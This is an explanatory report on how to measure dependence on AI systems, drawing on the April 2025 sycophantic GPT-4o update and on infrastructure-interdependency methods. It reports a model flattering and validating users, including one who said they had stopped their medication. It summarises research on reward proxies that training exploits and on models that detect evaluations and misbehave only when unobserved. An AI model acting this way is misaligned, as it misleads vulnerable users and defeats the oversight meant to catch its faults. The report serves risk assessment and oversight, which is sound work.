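# Measuring society's dependence on AI systems to judge what their failures would cost

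## What does it mean to depend on an AI system, and why would that raise the stakes?

People and organisations depend on an AI system when they act on what it produces, have built it into their work, and would struggle to do that work another way. Governments and engineers already study this kind of dependence for electricity, water and payments, because it largely determines how much damage a breakdown does. AI adds another problem, because a model can keep answering promptly and fluently while its answers are wrong or slanted, and the people who depend on it will keep acting on those answers until somebody notices. Measuring dependence could therefore help to estimate the damage a failure would do, and to decide how closely someone should check a given model for faults that its users would miss.

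### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new signal in the April update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. At the time, 500 million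 people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is the most people the update could have reached in a week, and nobody has counted how many it misled.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test material, generally looked good. Users also liked the update in an A/B test, where a small group gets the new version and the company compares reactions. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the over-the-top validation, but OpenAI gave priority to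 the performance metrics. They add that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so a method already existed.

Users detected the problem, and within days VentureBeat (2025) was collecting examples from X and Reddit. In one, a user posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI had started the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it patched the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted five days in all.

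The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version as the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The blatant sycophancy lasted five days, and the milder form lasted more than four months. The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. Cases gathered by journalists cannot show how many of those crises the flattery caused, but these make it hard to assume that the milder version was harmless. OpenAI was in a poor position to find out, because its investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence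 operations and not yet for signs of distress.

An outage is easy to notice because the service is unavailable or plainly broken. When ChatGPT and its rivals Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, Walker (2026) reported it that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. OpenAI had fixed its part by early afternoon, according to Android Authority's *Is ChatGPT down for you?* (2026).

### Use, reliance, integration and fallback

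Everyday speech runs several things together under "depending on AI", and they need separate names because they call for separate measurements.

*Use* is how many people employ a system and how often, regardless of how important the results are. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, with or without checking it. *Integration* is the extent to which the system is built into a process that people would have to redesign without it. A *fallback* is another way of doing the work, by people, simpler software or another model, that can take over in an acceptable time. *Dependence* combines reliance and integration with a weak or missing fallback, so that losing the system, or merely ceasing to trust it, is costly. *Criticality* is how much harm follows if the service that the AI supports fails or goes wrong, and *substitutability* is how quickly and cheaply the AI can be replaced.

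Suppose that twenty million people ask a chatbot trivia questions, while fifty operators of an electricity grid use another AI tool to decide how to route power. The chatbot has 400,000 times as many users, but hardly anyone depends on it, because they could use an encyclopedia instead and a wrong answer does little harm. The grid tool would not show up in any survey of AI use. Yet if the control room has rewritten its procedures around the tool, and the people who remember the old ones have retired, the operators depend on it almost completely, and so does everyone who gets electricity from them.

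Reliance can also be high without any integration. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to stop taking medication has built nothing around the chatbot and could have phoned a doctor. Much of the worry about the GPT-4o update concerned people in this position, and a measure that covered only institutions would miss them.

### Where subtle misbehaviour comes from

Subtle misbehaviour is wrong, slanted or harmful output that users do not easily notice. It can come from a flaw in training, tampering, or an unintended aim that the model picked up.

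The GPT-4o update is an example of a training flaw. Developers cannot measure "a good answer" directly, so they train on a proxy, such as ratings. Thumbs-up ratings presumably tracked quality well enough until developers trained the model to earn them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why a proxy that tracks the real goal well in ordinary data can still fail once a model is trained to maximise it. The paper also gives a condition under which maximising the proxy would be safe. If the training score is always within some amount ε of the true value, for any behaviour the model could adopt, then choosing the behaviour with the highest score loses at most 2ε of true value. But a small gap on the tested examples is little evidence of a small gap on untested behaviour, which training may still favour if it scores highly.

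Tampering needs less explanation: somebody with access to the training data, the model's files or its standing instructions slants the output on purpose.

The case of an unintended aim is more speculative. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who believe that a model pursues one objective when training has produced another. Their tests don't reveal the difference because both objectives lead to the same behaviour on the test cases. In the worst version listed, the model recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves well until misbehaviour is unlikely to be detected.

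In everyday use, all of these failures look like plausible answers to the user. The cause matters to testers because it affects whether a test can detect the failure. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April update, but a model that can recognise tests may pass however many it is given.

### The argument for measuring dependence

The harm from a subtle fault grows with four quantities:

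1. the number of outputs that people act on each day
2. the share of those outputs that are wrong without anyone catching it
3. the damage that each uncaught error does
4. the number of days until somebody finds the fault and replaces the system

Multiplied together, they give a rough total. Here are the trivia chatbot and the grid tool again, with invented numbers:

| | Trivia chatbot | Grid tool |
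|---|---|---|
| Outputs acted on per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong and uncaught | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage per uncaught error | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Days until found and replaced | 3 | 60 |
| Total harm | $3,000 | $1,200,000 |

The chatbot makes ten thousand times as many uncaught errors a day but does a four-hundredth of the harm. Most of that gap comes from the damage per error, which is also the least certain figure. It is an average, too, and on a real grid most bad recommendations might do no damage while a rare one might cause a blackout.

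Because the quantities are multiplied, the total is zero if any one of them is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki object to this property in models of catastrophic risk, where a disaster can still happen when one factor is absent. Multiplication seems right for this narrower calculation, since an output that nobody acts on does no damage through its readers.

Each part of dependence increases one of the four quantities. More reliance means people act on more outputs, and reliance without checking means more errors get through. Integration and the lack of a fallback lengthen the last quantity, which is the time it takes to find the fault plus the time it takes to replace the system. In April 2025, OpenAI took about three days to find the fault and two to replace the system, because it had an earlier version ready to restore. It had noticed the fault in the March version by the end of April but didn't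 replace that version until August, because the available replacements were worse at things OpenAI valued. Replacing a system also doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice.

Heavy use should make a fault easier to find, which is a fair objection to treating use as a measure of danger. Plenty of people used GPT-4o, and some of them complained loudly within hours. The objection applies much less to the grid tool, whose fifty users have no public forum and may all have learned the job from the same software. It also depends on the fault being glaring. Hundreds of millions of people had the March version too, and it took far longer to be withdrawn.

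Oversight, meaning all checking of a model's conduct by its developer, its users, auditors or regulators, takes skilled people and time. There is not enough of it to examine every deployment closely, so it should go where the product of the four quantities is large. Ordinary risk management already follows this rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, and notes that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The rule is only an approximation, because an extra hour of checking should go where it prevents the most harm, and that may not be a very dangerous system that already has good checkers. The 272 experts surveyed for the paper judged users and the general public the most vulnerable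 to AI risks, but put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. This weakens the incentive to check, since those who would have to pay for it are mostly not the people harmed when it isn't done.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry about dependence in AI safety. It describes how people could lose control gradually, without the sudden seizure of control or deliberate misuse involved in most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems also need human labour and thinking, which creates an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over the labour and thinking, that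 incentive weakens, and so does people's ability to steer. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to listen to its citizens. Failure in one system spreads to others, as when companies use economic power to gain political influence. In this scenario, people eventually can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop depending on people. This differs from the dependence defined above, in which people depend on machines, as a grid operator without a fallback does. The two problems tend to grow together, since an organisation that stops employing people for a task also loses those who could take it over again.

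To detect the process, they propose metrics of human influence in three areas. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services. These metrics are proposals without data behind them. They would measure how much AI does, but not whether the work could continue without it. The paper leaves open how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement, and where the tipping points lie.

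*Who's in Charge?* (2026) began measuring individuals' dependence through a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants. Among other patterns, it found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions and users appeared to carry them out word for word. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a problem for the forecast of permanent disempowerment, but not for the case for measuring dependence, because a grid operator who cannot work without a faulty tool is in trouble today, whether or not AI improves further.

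### Dependence as an obstacle to switching off

Later writers added the more immediate concern that people may find a fault and leave the system running anyway. Barrett and colleagues reach it through a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering, which models any system as a controller and a controlled process and looks for ways the control could fail. One failure they identify is that the human controllers see that they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. The reasons may be economic (revenue comes from the system), operational (a critical service would stop), political (powerful investors resist) or psychological (the people in charge have staked their reputations on the project). Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can keep both the legal authority to intervene and physical access to the off switch, while intervention becomes increasingly difficult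 because there is no workable alternative to the system. Independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work, and rehearsed transitions would make it easier to shut the system down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines who should hold the legal power to interrupt an AI system, cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that shutdown may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings.

The best observed case is again GPT-4o, although the stakes were modest. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep it. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work processes built around the model. About twice as many, 27%, described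 emotional attachment, a psychological kind of dependence that is the easiest to leave out of a measurement. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all in English and on one platform, so the percentages describe the protesters and not ChatGPT's users in general.

OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had presented the August removal as an upgrade, not a safety recall, and it might have gone ahead despite the same protests if it had thought the danger was serious. But GPT-5 was the safer model, at least according to an October 2025 comparison that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense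 Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. A replacement was already running, no essential service was at risk, and OpenAI had full authority over the switch throughout.

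## How is dependence on power, water and other infrastructure measured?

Engineers and economists measure dependence on electricity, water or telecommunications by estimating how much other activity stops when the supply stops. Their methods can provide both the damage a failure does and the recovery time, which the harm calculation needs. These methods only partly fit AI, because they count a service as working whenever it delivers something, even if the output is wrong.

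### Four kinds of connection

The most widely used classification comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. One of their examples is the failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite in 1998, which left many American hospitals unable to page their doctors. An interdependency is a dependency that runs both ways. A power station needs a communications network to control it, for instance, and the network needs the station's electricity. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguish four kinds, and an AI service can create all of them:

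| Kind | What connects the two systems | Example with an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs goods or resources from the other | A data centre needs electricity and cooling water |
| Cyber | One needs information from the other | A bank's fraud check waits for a model's answer |
| Geographic | One local event can disrupt both | A flood closes a data centre and the telephone exchange beside it |
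| Logical | Anything else, usually human decisions | A company stops training translators because it has an AI translator |

Physically, AI mostly depends on other infrastructure, rather than the reverse. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey estimate that global power demand from data centres could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI taking up around 70% of capacity. A power cut can therefore cause an AI outage that affects customers who still have power themselves.

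People's dependence on AI, in turn, is mainly cyber and logical. A cyber fault can do physical damage. When the Olympic Pipeline in Washington State ruptured in 1999 and leaked 277,000 gallons of petrol, investigators blamed the slow response, or lack of response, of its computerised control system. The pipeline closed for more than a year. Lorries and barges carried the petrol instead, but pump prices rose.

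Logical dependencies are harder to see. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts lump them under "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. This is a serious omission for AI because fallbacks usually disappear through management decisions that involve no physical change, such as when a company stops training translators. Petit and Lewis recommend collecting data on staffing requirements, training and internal procedures, which would also help show whether people could resume the work.

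Dependence can also be indirect. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit distinguish a first-order dependency, on a direct supplier, from a second-order one, on something the supplier needs. A hospital whose appointment software runs on another company's AI model has a second-order dependency on that model, and its managers may never have heard of the model's developer.

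### The inoperability model

Economists put numbers on these connections with a method from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for it. Leontief's input-output model starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other, and can forecast how a change in one industry affects the rest. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to failures. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gives the equation as:

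q = A\*q + c\*

- q is a list with one number for each sector, its *inoperability*: the share of planned production that the sector fails to deliver. Zero means normal operation and 1 means a complete stop.
- c\* is a list of the direct losses, meaning what the original event takes from each sector before any knock-on effects.
- A\* is a square table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of sector j's inoperability that passes to sector i.

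The asterisks distinguish A\* and c\* from their counterparts in Leontief's model, which are measured in money rather than shares of planned output. The list q appears on both sides of the equation because a sector that loses output passes some of the loss on to others. Solving for q gives q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying c\* by the inverse adds up the direct loss and the losses one step away, two steps away and so on.

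In an illustration with invented coefficients, an AI service loses half its function. Banking depends on the service with a coefficient of 0.2. Hospitals depend on the service and on banking, with a coefficient of 0.1 for each.

| Sector | Calculation | Inoperability |
|---|---|---|
| AI service | direct loss | 0.50 |
| Banking | 0.2 × 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hospitals | 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 | 0.06 |

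A sixth of the hospitals' loss comes through the banks, so a survey of the hospitals' own AI contracts would miss it. If the AI company also depended on banks to take payments, say with a coefficient of 0.1, its own loss would rise slightly, to 0.51, and everyone else's would rise too.

Analysts calculate the financial loss by multiplying each sector's inoperability by its planned output. One study of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States used inoperabilities of 26%, 20% and 7% for the first three days. It estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion, of which only $2.12 billion came directly from the loss of power.

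Ranking sectors by the share of output they lose can give different priorities from ranking them by dollars lost. Haimes describes a study of a power outage caused by an electromagnetic pulse, a burst from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that damages electronics. Coal and railways were among the sectors that lost the largest share of their output, while property and retail were among those that lost the most dollars. Neither ranking includes deaths, and Haimes notes that all the case studies presented concern financial effects "as opposed to life or death". The model gives the same number for a 6% loss in hospitals whether it means postponed check-ups or patients dying, so someone has to judge criticality separately.

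### What a purchase reveals about dependence

The coefficients usually come from national accounts, which record what sectors buy from each other. This causes two problems for measuring dependence on AI.

The first is the direction in which the model traces losses. In the standard version, each coefficient is the share of one sector's sales that go to another, so the model traces losses back to suppliers. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, point out that the model captures only these upstream effects. Applied to AI, it would estimate how much business the AI company loses when banks close. The coefficients in the illustration instead run from supplier to customer, so an analyst would have to find them elsewhere. Engineers sometimes define each coefficient directly as the influence of one infrastructure on another, as *Resilience of critical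 structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) does to model the effects of ageing.

The Ghosh model, a supply-side version, traces losses forward to customers, but its coefficients still depend on spending. If AI costs a bank 1% of the value of its output, the coefficient is 0.01, whether the bank could manage without AI for a year or would have to close that day. The same problem arises with electricity, since a factory may spend little on it but be unable to make anything without it.

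Sprintson and Oughton show how much this matters. They estimated the indirect losses from the Texas blackouts of February 2021 with three models. The "critical input" model assumes that when some percentage of electricity demand goes unmet, every sector loses the same percentage of its output. They also estimated the size of the original shock in several ways, two of which appear here:

| Model | Shock estimated from households cut off | Shock estimated from electricity not delivered |
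|---|---|---|
| Inoperability | $45.3 million | $130 million |
| Leontief and Ghosh combined | $118 million | $340 million |
| Critical input | $5.84 billion | $16.8 billion |

Changing the data roughly triples the estimated loss, while changing the model can multiply it by about 130. An earlier study by other researchers estimated the loss at $664 million, between the extremes. The lower estimates treat electricity as no more vital than anything else that costs the same, and the highest leave out backup generators and all other ways of coping. Much of the difference between the estimates therefore comes from how they treat fallbacks, which none of the three models measures.

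The range could be just as wide for AI. Haimes advises against using the inoperability model where customers have important substitutes, unless the analyst works out the effect of substitution separately. With AI, the analyst often needs to find out whether another model or a person could take over.

### Cascades

The inoperability model is linear, so doubling the original loss doubles every other loss. Real networks can also collapse suddenly. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks in which every node (a power station, say, or a computer) needs one partner in the other network. They removed some nodes at random and followed the damage:

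1. The partners of the removed nodes fail too.
2. The first network breaks into pieces, and every node cut off from the main piece stops working.
3. The partners of those nodes fail, which breaks up the second network, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

A single random network needs an average of one link per node to hold together, but the coupled pair needs about 2.45. With an average of four links per node, a single network survives until about 75% of its nodes are removed, while the pair collapses when about 39% are. The pair collapses abruptly, going from nearly a third of its nodes working to almost none. Well-connected hubs make a single network sturdier but help much less in a coupled pair, because a hub may depend on a node with very few links.

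These results depend on the assumption that a node stops as soon as its partner does. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, 2014) replaced the abstract power network with models that include the physics of a grid. In these models, more coupling between power and communications made the system less vulnerable, presumably because better communication helps operators contain a fault. The exception was the most extreme case, in which any communications failure immediately caused a grid failure.

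The same distinction applies to the grid operators' AI tool. If the equipment holds its last safe setting when the tool stops sending instructions, and the operators can then take over, the tool may make the grid more reliable. If the equipment acts only on the tool's instructions, an AI outage causes a blackout. Switching the tool off in a drill would show which design is in place, but counting connections would not.

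### Recovery time inside an organisation

Individual organisations use a simpler method, business impact analysis. They list their activities and ask the managers of each one how much harm an interruption would do after an hour, a day or a week. They use the answers to set the *maximum tolerable downtime*, the longest interruption they can accept. They then find out what staff, software and suppliers each activity needs, and set a *recovery time objective*, a time limit for getting each of these working again. The limit has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because staff also need time to clear the backlog.

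Comparing the time an activity needs to recover from an outage with the time it can tolerate one comes closer to measuring dependence than anything in the national accounts, because it includes the fallback. Suppose a hospital uses AI to pick out urgent scans and can tolerate four hours without it. If radiologists can start sorting the scans by hand within two hours, the hospital is covered. Five years later the department has cut its rota, and finding enough radiologists would take three days. The hospital uses the same tool just as often and pays the same price, but the ratio of recovery time to tolerable outage has risen from 0.5 to 18. That ratio would be a reasonable first measure of dependence for any single activity.

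The figures come from managers' estimates, which may be optimistic until somebody rehearses the switch. Each organisation also plans alone, so a hospital that intends to hire temporary radiologists when its tool fails may have to compete for the same agency's staff with every other hospital that uses the tool.

Economists have added recovery time to the inoperability model too. The dynamic version gives each sector a resilience coefficient for how quickly it recovers, and adds up the losses day by day. In the electromagnetic pulse study, restoring power in 30 days instead of 60 cut the estimated losses by $12 billion. A similar calculation for AI could estimate the value of keeping a second model ready or keeping people in practice.

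### Output that keeps flowing but is wrong

All of these methods measure undelivered output. Inoperability is the share of planned production that a sector doesn't deliver, so an AI service that answers every question on time has an inoperability of zero, even if one answer in fifty is harmful. The equation then gives zero for banking and hospitals as well. A node in a cascade model either works or doesn't, and a business impact analysis measures time only from when somebody notices an interruption. All three methods would have shown no disruption during the five days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

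Some of the inoperability model's developers recognized this problem in 2008. In *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, Haimes, Santos and colleagues warn that systems that act on each other's data can pass on errors, and that an attack would be hard to detect if the false data stayed within normal ranges. They conclude that risk analysis must also track "apparently innocuous manipulations of data". They describe a separate model for cyber attacks on a single facility, but the equation for the whole economy has no term for false data.

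One way to extend it would be to add a second equation of the same form, e = De + s, where e is the share of each sector's output that is wrong without anyone catching it, and s is the share that starts out wrong in that sector. Each entry of D is the product of two numbers: the share of one sector's work that relies on another's output, and the fraction of errors in that output that the first sector misses.

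Suppose that 2% of the AI service's answers are wrong. Banking relies on the service for 20% of its decisions, hospitals rely on it for 10% of theirs and on banking for another 10%, and everyone misses half of the errors. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones:

| Sector | Outage: output lost | Silent fault: output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI service | 50% | 2% |
| Banking | 10% | 0.2% |
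| Hospitals | 6% | 0.11% |

The silent fault affects far less hospital output per day than the outage, but it can last much longer. Over 60 days, it spoils a total of 6.6% of one day's output, slightly more than is lost in a full day of the outage. A wrong treatment will also often do more harm than a postponed one.

The second column corresponds to the "wrong and uncaught" share in the harm calculation, and it depends heavily on the fraction of errors that people miss. No infrastructure method supplies that fraction, so it has to come from studies of people checking AI output. The extension is also linear, which suits shortages better than errors. For example, if a bank writes one wrong answer into its lending rules, the error affects every later loan.

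Once a silent fault is discovered, users stop trusting the system, and the result is something like an outage. This ends the errors but causes lost output. An organisation without a fallback therefore suffers two losses, first from the errors and then from the interruption. Existing methods can estimate the loss from the interruption as they stand.

Cleaning up is harder after a silent fault than after a crash. Organisations normally set a *recovery point objective*, a limit on how much recent data they are willing to lose, often a few hours' worth. After a crash, they can then restore a backup from just before it. If a silent fault lasts 60 days, the recent backups also contain its errors, and staff would have to work out when it began and review two months of decisions.

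### Finding AI in the national accounts

Even the unextended model needs data that nobody has for AI, because no national accounts table lists AI as a supplier in usable detail. According to Haimes, the most detailed American tables cover about 500 sectors and are updated every five years, while the annual tables cover about 60. Statisticians fix the sectors in advance and count AI sales under software, data processing and hosting. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users about two and a half years after its launch, which is half the time between updates of the detailed tables.

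A more detailed table would still leave out a lot of AI use. The accounts record a hospital's purchase of a records system with built-in AI as software, and they record nothing when an employee uses a free chatbot. Also, when AI gets cheaper, spending on it can fall while people come to depend on it more.

Governments could collect the missing information directly, through registers in which organisations list the AI systems they depend on. Without a full table, they could still score each AI provider on a few indicators, as financial supervisors do with systemically important banks.

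Another approach is to treat AI as part of the workforce. Haimes describes an estimate of what it would cost to call up the US National Guard, about half of whose 460,000 members had civilian jobs. The analysts had no table of purchases from the National Guard, so they assumed that its members were spread across the economy like other workers. They removed about 0.14% of the workforce from every sector and used the model to estimate the cost, which came to about $50 billion a year. An analyst could do the same for an AI outage. If a tenth of a sector's staff would work 20% more slowly without AI, the sector's direct loss is about 2%, which goes into c\*. The analyst would need to know which workers use AI, for which tasks, and how much slower they would be without it.

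## What do usage data show about how much people rely on AI?

AI companies hold the most detailed records of who uses AI and for which tasks, because every conversation with an online chatbot passes through their computers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes statistics from these records in its Economic Index, and OpenAI does the same in a series called Signals. Both give a good picture of what people ask for, but reliance means acting on the answer, which mostly happens outside the chat. The closest measures of reliance are how often people hand over a whole task, how much they let the AI decide, and how many tell the chatbot that they can't manage without it.

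### From conversations to statistics

Company researchers mostly don't read the conversations. A language model reads and labels them, and the researchers see the totals. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, describes how OpenAI produced the newest edition of its data, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 26 October:

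1. OpenAI samples 1,000,000 messages a month from consumer accounts whose owners have declared that they are adults.
2. A model sorts each message into one of 23 categories. Other classifiers decide whether it concerns work, which work activity it resembles, and whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is just expressing a feeling.
3. OpenAI adds up the labels and adds random noise to every figure.
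4. It withholds any figure that covers 100 or fewer messages, after weighting.

OpenAI adds the noise using differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect the published figures. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy but noisier figures. At an epsilon of 1, which OpenAI used for July to September 2026, any given result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a particular record in the data as without it.

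Anthropic also uses a tool called Clio, which has a model write a short description of each conversation, groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. This can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for.

The fourth step is a sensible protection for users, but it makes dependence harder to measure because it hides small groups doing critical work. In a worldwide figure, 100 messages out of a million is one in 10,000. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so if they all wrote equally often, a group would need about 100,000 members to appear in the data, far more than the fifty grid operators. Finding such small groups requires surveys of organisations.

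### Company and consumer use

In September 2026, 32.2% of consumer requests to ChatGPT were about work, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The number of work requests may still have risen, because ChatGPT has far more users now, so the lower share doesn't show that people rely on it less at work. The data also exclude Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's *agent* (an AI system that can open files, run programs and take other actions by itself). OpenAI acknowledges in notes quoted by Rijo that the figures "likely understate business use".

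The consumer data do contain one sign of reliance at work. Making decisions is the most common work activity among American users, at 21.6% of work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. Someone who asks for help with a decision presumably intends to make one, although the log doesn't record whether they followed the answer.

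Business use is growing differently, with more change in what businesses ask for than in how often they ask. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), business users send about three times as many requests to its large reasoning models, which are meant for harder problems, as they did seven months earlier. Their total requests grew by a factor of only 1.4, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

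*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between companies and consumers. It compares use of Codex with use of ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026, measuring output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

| | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
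| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A small minority of users accounts for most of the output. The average engineer with a company account gets 26.8% of their tokens from the Codex agent, but Codex produces 88.3% of all tokens that these engineers receive. Among lawyers, the figures are 1.9% and 17.6%. An average over all staff would therefore miss the few people in a department who have handed much of their work to an agent and whose work might stop without it.

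Usage at OpenAI shows how fast work habits can change. In its legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of AI output rose from almost none in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to 75% within a month. An annual survey of dependence could miss such a change completely. OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other workplaces today, though, because they pay nothing for extra use and get plenty of help from colleagues.

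None of these usage data show integration, because logs record requests and not the procedures around them. *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. This pattern would be expected to wear away a company's fallback gradually, as people who know the old method keep their jobs but eventually leave and aren't replaced. The companies all chose Claude and agreed to talk about it, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

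### Delegation and autonomy

The newest edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, June 2026) counts a conversation as *automated* if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input. This includes a single instruction, such as "translate this document", and a series of corrections, such as asking for an email and then for a more casual version. A person's automation share is the fraction of their conversations that are automated. The June edition uses this share to compare users instead of giving one figure for everybody.

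Anthropic also scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. It compared its chat products with Claude Code, a coding agent that people also use for other work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the rest because they brought different tasks. Better models explain only some of the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations with Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model.

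When people use AI to produce a blog post or article, the median chat conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt. Each round gives the person a chance to notice mistakes, although they may use the rounds only to adjust the tone.

Autonomy is still an imperfect measure of reliance, because the scale rates how many choices the task leaves open. Translation and arithmetic score lowest because the source text or the numbers largely determine the answer. But someone who can't read the target language relies on a translation completely. A nurse who asks for a drug dose leaves Claude almost no discretion, yet a wrong answer could kill the patient. A fault in a low-autonomy task would be easy to define, but the user might not catch it.

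For agents, a more useful measure may be the size of the task people hand over. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of personal users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The estimates cover what people asked for, whether or not Codex managed it, and come from a 0.1% sample of personal users who let OpenAI train on their data. Even so, a twelvefold increase in five months is too large to be explained by noise in the model's estimates.

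As tasks get longer, people have less time to check each one. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The top 1% ran at least 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

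That last figure is the best evidence in the usage data about how much people check AI's work. It suggests a practical limit, because few employees can spend half their week reading, but it doesn't measure how much they check. According to Wilmers and colleagues, employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If those tools run on the same model as the agents, they could miss the same faults.

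### Conversations that reveal dependence

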